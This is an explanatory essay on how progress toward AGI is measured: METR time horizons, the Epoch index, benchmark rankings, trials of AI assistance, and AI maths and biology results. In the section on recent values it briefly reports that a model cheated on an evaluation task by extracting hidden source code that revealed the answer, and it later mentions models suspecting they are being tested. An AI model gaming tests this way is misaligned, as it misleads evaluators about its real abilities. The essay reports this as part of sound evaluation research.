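Claims of progress toward AGI usually rest on results from many models, so trends should be measured on a scale that keeps its meaning as the models improve. Percentage scores do not, because the same gain can remove very different shares of the remaining errors. A rise from 50 to 52 percent removes one error in 25, while a rise from 96 to 98 percent removes half of them. A benchmark also saturates when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. If 2 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will score only 98 percent. A chart of scores near the maximum flattens even if the models are improving as fast as ever.

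Evaluators can switch to a harder test, but they can connect its scale to the old one only through models that took both tests. The range of tasks also has to stay stable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and publishes a well-known chart of AI progress, replaced its set of tasks in January 2026. METR (2026) acknowledged that this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Lower estimates for older models and a higher one for a newer model make a trend steeper, even though the models themselves haven't changed.

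The points on such a chart are also less independent than they look. Successive models from one company share data, methods and sometimes an underlying network, and companies copy each other's techniques. Twenty models may therefore provide no more evidence about a trend than a handful of unrelated ones, and the usual formula for the uncertainty of a fitted line does not account for this.

### METR's time horizon

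METR measures models in human working time rather than percentages. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

The task set that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between about a second and 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program marks the result as a pass or a fail. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and measures a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29 percent of the tasks lack usable measurements, so their lengths are expert estimates.

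The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, h was about 12 hours and β about 0.6. The curve predicts that this model succeeds at 98 percent of one-minute tasks and 82 percent of one-hour tasks. It also predicts 30 percent success on 48-hour tasks, though METR had no tasks that long. The horizon for 80 percent success, h × (1/4)^(1/β), is only about 70 minutes.

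Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, on which a straight line means a constant doubling time. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR does not use the release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding, not an assumption of the method.

People often misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and that AI systems usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do 12 hours of an employee's normal work, because METR's testers, like new hires, had no background knowledge of the project, and the tasks are tidier than most jobs. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model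 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

#### The latest values

By spring 2026, the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the leading models' abilities. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Later that month, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

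METR responded on November 20 with a task set that includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold per year. Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR's own account, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the title continues with a warning that these capabilities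 are getting harder to measure.

#### Criticisms and replies

The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much an estimate can change while the model stays the same. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the value METR first reported, and most of the other values come from a March 2026 METR note that tested alternative analyses.

| Analysis | 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First report, February 2026 | about 14.5 hours |
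| After METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The third row seems backwards because extra successes lower the model's horizon. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole fitted curve, which then reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. The figure for private tasks is low because Claude Opus 4.6 did especially well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR interprets the gap as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

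METR replies to such criticisms that reasonable alternative analyses mostly give results within its published ranges, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis. Both points are fair, but the ranges are so wide that staying within them is little reassurance. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is close to the estimate for the model's predecessor, and the upper end is more than a working week.

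METR's time horizon trend is more robust than its horizon estimates for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR does not do, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are and make the slope wrong too.

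Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. They estimated how difficult each task is for AI and compared this with its human time. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version of the curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard one did on all twelve of their measures. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that tasks longer than 30 hours, such as those METR has since added, may follow a different pattern. METR had already conceded in March that human time is "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model.

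### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a form of item response theory, the method that Desai and colleagues applied to individual questions. Epoch can score a model that hasn't been tested on every benchmark, so it can add hard new benchmarks as old ones saturate, provided that enough models have been tested on both.

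The drawback is that the index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an index of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can say from these scores that Astra is about 1 percent more capable than Fable, or how many points an average adult would get. The ranking also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Astra scores a record 170 on the mathematics version, but on the software version it scores 164 and Fable scores 167, so Fable could rank first on an index with more software benchmarks.

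METR's hours are easier to understand, but the two measures may be more alike than they appear. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to calculate an ability score for each model, without converting it into time, and rescaled the scores to fit METR's chart. The rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's line, and closer to it than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved time horizons were. METR's chart may work better as an ability index labelled in hours than as a literal record of task lengths.

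Both charts have risen quickly, but neither is a strong check on the other because they could share a bias. Both rely heavily on tasks that a program can mark, and companies can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. If that training helps less with other work, both charts will overstate general progress.

### What caused the rise, and where it ends

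A rising trend line is observational evidence, so it is as weak a guide to causes as a comparison of two models that differ in size, data and training method. Developers have also had increasing help from AI over the period the line covers, which is another difference between older and newer models.

A November 2026 dispute over METR's report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic illustrates the difficulty. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models have improved on the ECI about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing research probably caused most of this acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that it also fits a sudden jump when the larger Mythos models arrived,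 followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) largely accepts METR's account but attributes some of the speed-up to progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. A jump from building a bigger model happens once, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could keep accelerating progress. The graph doesn't show which explanation is right. It would help if Anthropic randomly chose which research projects could use AI and compared how quickly the two groups advanced.

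A trend also doesn't show where growth will end. Many kinds of growth begin exponentially and then level off, following an S-shaped curve. If horizons were following such a curve toward a ceiling of 1,000 hours, they would be at 38.5 hours when an exponential trend reached 40, a 4 percent difference that METR's measurements could not detect. When the exponential reached 1,000 hours, about 17 months later at the current rate, the S-curve would be at only 500. METR does not fit S-curves to its data because, with no sign yet of a slowdown, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

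Recent trend-based forecasts have been too low more often than too high. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by November the leading models had reached about a working week, though on a different set of tasks. *Think Fast*, a study of how well models perform without writing out their reasoning, used data up to April 2026 to predict that their time horizon without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. By contrast, Metavert extended METR's faster recent trend to predict week-long tasks by late 2026, which was about right.

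A forecast can change greatly depending on which past period it extrapolates from. A horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 400 hours in a year. If it doubled every seven months, close to the average from 2019 to 2025, it would reach about 130 hours.

Extending a trend line to new kinds of work is even riskier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) criticises people who convert ECI scores into METR-style hours and apply them to real research. At 80 percent success, these converted horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. This is strong evidence against using the charts this way, but it does not show that METR mismeasured horizons on its own tasks. METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude.

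### What a ranking can show

Some researchers think benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring them. The best-known advocate of this view is the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Hardt considers them badly flawed and has studied why they drove progress anyway.

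The main evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, so the old scores had overstated how well they would do on new photographs. But the models finished in nearly the same order. Hardt argues that this is typical of good benchmarks. Their scores depend on accidental features of the test, but their rankings often stay the same on a new test, so researchers who adopt whichever method ranks higher will usually make real progress.

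If an answer key is wrong on 5 percent of items, or the questions are unusually easy, every model's score shifts in much the same way and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when an error affects some models more than others, as when only one company has trained on the test questions. Language models are especially prone to this because their training data differ so much. Hardt and colleagues found that rankings from different benchmarks agreed much better once they had given every model the same training for each test. Outsiders can rarely do this with a company's private model, so rankings of the leading systems deserve less trust than the ImageNet results suggest.

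A reliable ranking is enough to show that a newer model beats its predecessor at a certain kind of task, but not by how much. If the order differs between mathematics and software, as it does for Astra and Fable, there may be no single answer to which model is ahead. A ranking also does not show what level any model has reached. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes trying six models on Epoch's own work in November. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

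Most definitions of AGI refer to a level of ability, usually a human one, so a ranking of models cannot show that any has reached it. Adding people to the ranking would help only if the test worked the same way for them as for the models, because Hardt's argument depends on errors affecting everyone ranked alike.

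## Evidence from real work and unsolved problems

A model can do well on a benchmark and badly at tasks the benchmark leaves out. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. Evaluators can depend less on benchmarks by running trials in which people use AI for realistic work, or by checking whether AI systems solve problems that nobody has solved.

### Designing a trial of AI assistance

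A company that compares employees who use AI with those who don't will learn little about the AI, because the most skilled or motivated employees may have adopted it first. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning access to the AI at random. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, many of them adapted from medicine, economics and psychology. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research on AI, but many of the individual practices have a long record in other fields.

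The researcher first decides whether to assign people, teams or tasks at random. Employees with AI may pass useful templates to colleagues in the comparison group. That group then improves too, which makes the AI look less helpful than it is, so assigning whole teams can be safer. In a small trial, chance might put most of the experts in one group. To prevent this, the researcher measures everyone's expertise and experience with AI beforehand, then randomises separately within each level of expertise and experience.

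The comparison group should have everything the AI group has except the AI, including the same training and a similar interface. People who know they have been denied AI may still become discouraged, which exaggerates its benefit, or work harder to prove themselves, which hides it. Some may use AI secretly, and some people in the AI group may not use it. The main analysis still compares everyone according to the group they were randomly assigned to. Suppose AI saves an hour per task for those who use it, but only 60 percent of the AI group do. The measured saving is then 36 minutes. That is the right figure for a manager deciding whether to offer the tool, but it understates how much the tool helps people who use it. Dropping the non-users would not reliably correct this, because they may differ from the users in skill.

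The researcher also commits to one primary outcome in advance, because the choice of outcome can decide the result. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code without a matching rise in the software they released. A trial that counted lines of code would have found a much larger benefit than one that counted releases. If people grade the work, they should not know which group produced it.

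The guidelines replace the usual 5 percent significance threshold with 0.5 percent for new claims about AI. This makes false positives rarer but requires a larger trial. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, a researcher needs about 100 people per group at the usual threshold and about 170 at the stricter one.

### METR's trials with software developers

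Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit the use of AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Because each developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers are unlikely to explain the result.

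Tasks took developers 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent range 2 to 39 percent), although they had expected it to save time. The developers were experts working on code they knew very well, with the tools of early 2025. Someone new to a project has more to learn from an AI system and might well have saved time.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers than in the first trial refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included zero.

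These estimates are probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has 100 two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20 percent of the total time. If the developer withholds half of the 40, the measured saving will be only 12.5 percent. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much.

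Researchers can avoid the refusals by giving every participant some AI. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script for further training a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Fixing the task also prevented participants from choosing an easier one. But the design cannot measure how much either model helps compared with no AI, and a single task may happen to suit one model.

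Evidence from ordinary work points the other way. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks its users went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written article, summarises an analysis by Yining Hua of Harvard, which found that the rate at which projects accepted the developers' code hardly changed. Because the order hit all users at once, the result doesn't depend on which developers chose to switch. But developers might have put off their hardest work until the model came back, and a count of accepted contributions misses improvements in quality.

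Both findings can be true. Opus 4.8 may be closer to Fable 5 than Opus 4.6 is, and a faster model won't get more code accepted if developers must wait for colleagues to review it. The pilot is better evidence of what a model can do, while the shutdown is better evidence of how it changes a workplace.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

By mid-2025, leading models outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, and governments worried that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the benchmark results carried over to a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks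 that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before grading so that graders could not tell who had used AI.

The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks. The second row below includes everyone, and the third includes only those who attended nearly all the sessions.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
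| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the trial provides little information about this outcome. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They found no significant benefit from AI, but the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6 times.

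Other parts of the data suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but the steps are not independent, because the same people took them in sequence. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is exploratory. The difference in growing cells among regular attenders is significant at the usual threshold, but not at the stricter one in the 2026 guidelines.

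The trial does show that a high score on a biology benchmark is a poor guide to how much a model will help a beginner. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and can often recognise a bad answer, whereas beginners may not know what to ask or which answers to distrust. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a hand movement is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

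### Results about superseded models

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. If the leading models' time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, they would have roughly tripled between those dates. By the time OpenAI released Astra, the results were a year old. The available models also changed during the trial. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on August 7 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. If the researchers had used the same models throughout, readers would have known exactly what was tested, but the models would have been even older.

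Asking whether the model or the person limited the work can help a reader judge how soon a result will become outdated. When participants had to join pieces of DNA, models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which a better model could correct. Difficulties with manual skill will probably last longer. Reynolds adds that a new model doesn't make the whole study obsolete, because the tasks, entry rules and scoring can often be reused. Claims about the model's output, however, need new evidence.

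Researchers could also link old and new models through a series of comparisons. If people in one trial worked 1.3 times as fast with a model as without AI, and people in another worked 1.8 times as fast with its successor as with the first model, the successor might make people about 2.3 times as fast as they would be without AI (1.3 × 1.8). This estimate holds only if both trials used similar people and tasks.

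### What such trials show about the AI alone

A trial of AI assistance compares how people perform with and without AI, so it doesn't measure what the AI can do by itself. Suppose people score 60 on a task without AI and 75 with it. The AI might score 20 by itself and help only by checking spelling, or it might score 90 by itself and lose 15 points when people overrule it. The trial would find a 15-point benefit in both cases.

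Poor results for people with AI are just as ambiguous. In the biology trial, some participants hardly used the models and 40 percent never uploaded an image, so they may have missed help the models could have given. But those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, which counts against the idea that more use alone would have helped.

Measuring the AI and the people separately and then combining the results is also risky. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 10 percent of legal memos and lawyers usually catch 90 percent of such mistakes. Multiplying suggests that only 1 percent of the memos will go out with a serious mistake. But Reynolds points out that a better model may make mistakes that are harder to notice, such as leaving out an important case instead of inventing one. If lawyers catch only half of these, 5 percent of the memos will go out with a serious mistake.

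OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a high degree of autonomy, so a trial of whether a system meets it needs a third group of tasks that the AI does alone, with the same graders. Kelly Hong's test of models on Epoch AI's own work came close to this, and no model passed. Tests with an answer key for every question rarely check whether a system stops when it should. *Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes a simulated office job in which a few of the rules in the manual conflict. The system has to notice the conflict and ask for more information or refer the case to a manager.

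### Problems without an answer key

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Hawkins proposes another way to rule out memorisation, which is to train a system only on material from before a discovery and ask it to make the discovery. His example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined existing research in a new way. Training a leading model from scratch on old data would be very expensive, whereas testing one on an unsolved problem requires no special training. The evaluator still has to search the literature, since somebody may have solved the problem under another name.

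Many solutions are also easy to check. Mathematicians can judge a proof without knowing how the model found it, and a computer can check one written in Lean, if the formal statement matches the original problem.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. About 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). These proofs are the most secure part of the release. OpenAI itself warned that results without such code might contain mistakes (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

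OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. More of the manuscripts may contain errors, since one day is too short to find most of the mistakes in hundreds of research papers. The manuscripts also should not be counted as 722 independent pieces of evidence, because there were about two per problem on average and one mistake could invalidate several.

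### How many problems the model attempted

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model produced results on 372 of them, or about 9 percent, but fully solved a smaller share because the 372 include partial progress. Without the total, readers could not tell whether the model solves most of the open problems it tries or very few.

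The number of attempts affects how far to trust a model's unverified proofs, though not whether a verified proof is correct. Even a model with a low error rate can produce many false results if it tries enough problems. Suppose a model correctly solves 340 of 4,000 problems and produces a convincing but wrong proof for 1 percent of the others. About 37 of its proofs would then be wrong, or one in ten of the problems it appears to have solved.

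Failed attempts also add to the computing used per result. Chen reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If each failure took as much as a success, the total per result was equivalent to about 32 hours of use, because the model tried nearly eleven problems for every one on which it succeeded or made progress.

Even a success rate based on all 4,000 problems is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose them. Specialists have tried for decades to solve some open problems, while others are open because hardly anyone has tried them. A company could raise its rate by adding more of the second kind. To measure progress, an evaluator could draw problems at random from a published list, record how many people have worked on each, and give the same sample to successive models. The evaluator would have to replace each solved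 problem with a new one of similar difficulty, but nobody can measure a problem's difficulty exactly before someone solves it.

The achievement is remarkable even at 9 percent. Few if any mathematicians could make progress on hundreds of open problems across so many subjects, and the model mostly received a single prompt for each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Using a single prompt also makes the result easier to interpret, since it leaves little room for people to guide the model towards a solution.

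### Human help and the CRISPR-like system

Scientific discoveries outside mathematics are often harder to attribute. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. The system's function was still unknown in early October.

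Several explanations fit these facts. Claude may have found the system independently, since two groups searching the same databases can notice the same thing. Claude may have been trained on the team's conversations, which would be contamination by material that outsiders cannot search. Or Anthropic's researchers may have steered the search more than the announcement suggested. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and considered the last explanation more likely. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If that is right, it rules out the second explanation but not the third.

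The enzyme system is equally real under all three, but they differ in how much credit Claude deserves, which matters for a claim about AGI. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing every instruction its staff gave the agents, along with the candidates they rejected. An outside team could then repeat the search with less guidance and see whether the agents still found the system.

Hawkins offers a scale for reporting how much guidance people give a system. At the lowest level, they give it a specific problem and tell it what the solution should include. At the middle level, they name only a type of problem. At the highest, they name a field and leave the system to find problems worth solving. OpenAI's model received specific problems, apparently without much advice on how to solve them, so it falls between the lowest and middle levels. An agent that chose to look for CRISPR-like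 systems would rank higher than one that was told what to look for, even if both found the same enzyme.

An AI system's result can count as a discovery even if it builds on earlier human work, just as mathematicians rely on theorems that other people proved. A fair account of the discovery states what was already known, including any unpublished results that people had given the system, and then what the system added.

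### From solved problems to general ability

A system's ability to solve open problems in mathematics may not justify the conclusion that it can do almost any intellectual work. Reynolds examines this kind of inference using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's idea of projectibility, which concerns whether a pattern in observed cases justifies a conclusion about unobserved ones. For example, every emerald examined so far is green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that emeralds are green if first examined before 2030 and blue otherwise. Examining more emeralds today can't distinguish between the two.

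Likewise, OpenAI's results fit the hypothesis that the model can solve hard problems in general. They also fit the hypothesis that it can solve hard problems that come with a complete statement and a clear test of success. Reynolds recommends comparing the evidence with the claim on five points:

| | The mathematics release | A claim about general work |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An unreleased model | A product that people can use |
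| Cases | About 4,000 mathematics problems | Tasks from every kind of job |
| Conditions | A full problem statement, mostly one prompt | Vague or changing instructions |
| Outcome | A correct proof | Work that an employer would accept |
| Period | Up to October 2026 | The coming year |

They differ on all five, and each difference needs its own evidence. Sellers of legal research software claimed without such evidence that their tools were free of invented content because they drew on real legal databases. Reynolds cites an evaluation that found invented content in the answers to more than 17 percent of queries.

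Supporters of the broad reading can still make a good case. Finding a proof requires choosing an approach, noticing when it is failing, and keeping a long argument consistent, and these abilities are useful in most intellectual work. The same model succeeded in many branches of mathematics, so it did not rely on a trick that works in only one. Reynolds also describes a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models and 12 tests, in which models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Nobody believes the odd hypothesis about emeralds, although it fits the data. If sceptics invent a new restriction after every success, no evidence could persuade them.

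There is a reason for the restriction to problems with a clear test of success, however. Developers can reward models for correct answers to such problems during training, which fits METR's November finding that models did worse on open-ended tasks. The statistical evidence may also be out of date. Reynolds cites Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024 but only 64 percent after models trained to reason at length appeared. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a second factor, but the drop suggests that abilities that once rose together may now be less closely linked.

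On current evidence, the sceptics have the stronger argument. The release shows an exceptional and broad ability in mathematics, but there is some support for the hypothesis that this ability depends on a clear test of success, and that hypothesis makes different predictions about other work. Evaluators could test those predictions by giving models from several companies the same samples of open problems and office tasks, having experts grade the office work blind, and checking whether success at one predicts success at the other. One model would not be enough, because its single mathematics score can't explain why it fails at some office tasks and not others.

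If success in mathematics and success at office tasks went together across many unrelated models, a new success in mathematics would be evidence about office work. Evaluators could then test the next link, perhaps from office work to work that takes months or involves other people. Reynolds calls this composition, and the conclusion extends only as far as the links that someone has tested. An employer who only wants to know whether a model can handle the office tasks can test it on those tasks directly.

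## Reporting results and having them checked by outsiders

ARC Prize published the harness, the cost and all six runs behind Astra's score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Without those details, outsiders could not have known that the score depended on OpenAI's memory features. Reports on AI models usually contain much less, so readers have to take the score on trust.

### What a report should contain

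An evaluator who had carried out the card-game test of learning might report it as follows (the figures are invented):

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-6 Astra learns invented card games from written rules at least as well as the median adult |
| System | The September 3, 2026 release at its highest reasoning effort, through OpenAI's own service, October 5 to 9 |
| Harness | The exact code, instructions and notepad |
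| Items | The program that generates the 60 games, with its starting number |
| Item-level results | Every answer and its score, for Astra and for each anonymous participant |
| Attempts | One per question; one run abandoned after a network failure, with its partial results |
| Exclusions | 22 of 400 people failed both attention checks; the human median is 64 without them and 62 with them |
| Cost | $2,100 for Astra and $14,000 for the participants |

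The item-level results are the most useful part for a critic. They let a reader remove a faulty game, count points gained instead of the share of the possible gain, or compare two models question by question, none of which is possible with an average. Desai and colleagues released the data from their study of 56 benchmarks, so anyone can now try the correction for model size that they left for future work.

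The report should include any abandoned runs, because an evaluator could otherwise abandon every run that started badly. It should give the cost of the test so that other evaluators can judge whether they can afford to repeat it. It should also state the claim being tested, because readers will otherwise supply their own and could take a result about 60 card games as evidence that a model can learn any job.

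### Evaluation Cards

Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards to collect what is publicly known about a result and show readers what is missing. Their framework, derived from 52 papers on evaluation practice, covers a test's design, preparation, running, later maintenance and publication. The system takes most of its information from existing databases because earlier schemes that relied on people completing forms never became widely used.

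Each card records which part of a benchmark a score comes from. For example, one card shows that GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a set of competition problems, comes from the advanced section of a 500-problem selection. The card also shows whether the settings needed to rerun the test are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports give a different score.

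When Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 published results, 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting, usually the maximum answer length or the temperature. For tests of AI agents, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run were always missing. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a model's result on the same benchmark, the developers supplied none of the basic settings, while the outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of them on average.

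These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a setting may appear in a technical report that the databases did not capture, and some reasoning models do not let users choose a temperature at all. The cards also measure only whether information is present, so a company could fill in every field for a badly designed benchmark. The fields for rerunning a test leave out the hardware and the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

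### Guidance from governments

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 best-practice document from the government AI institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detail on how to run a test. It tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and the logs of any AI model that graded the answers. They should record the model version, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code and whether safeguards were on. They should also label each run as debugging, development or final, and record the settings they tried and discarded. If a model says it suspects it is being tested, they should report this with the results.

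The document asks evaluators to keep their logs but does not require them to publish them. It also excludes several subjects that matter for AGI, including how to build a new test, how to test agents in depth, how to run trials of AI assistance, and how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of its advice and still greatly overstate what a score shows.

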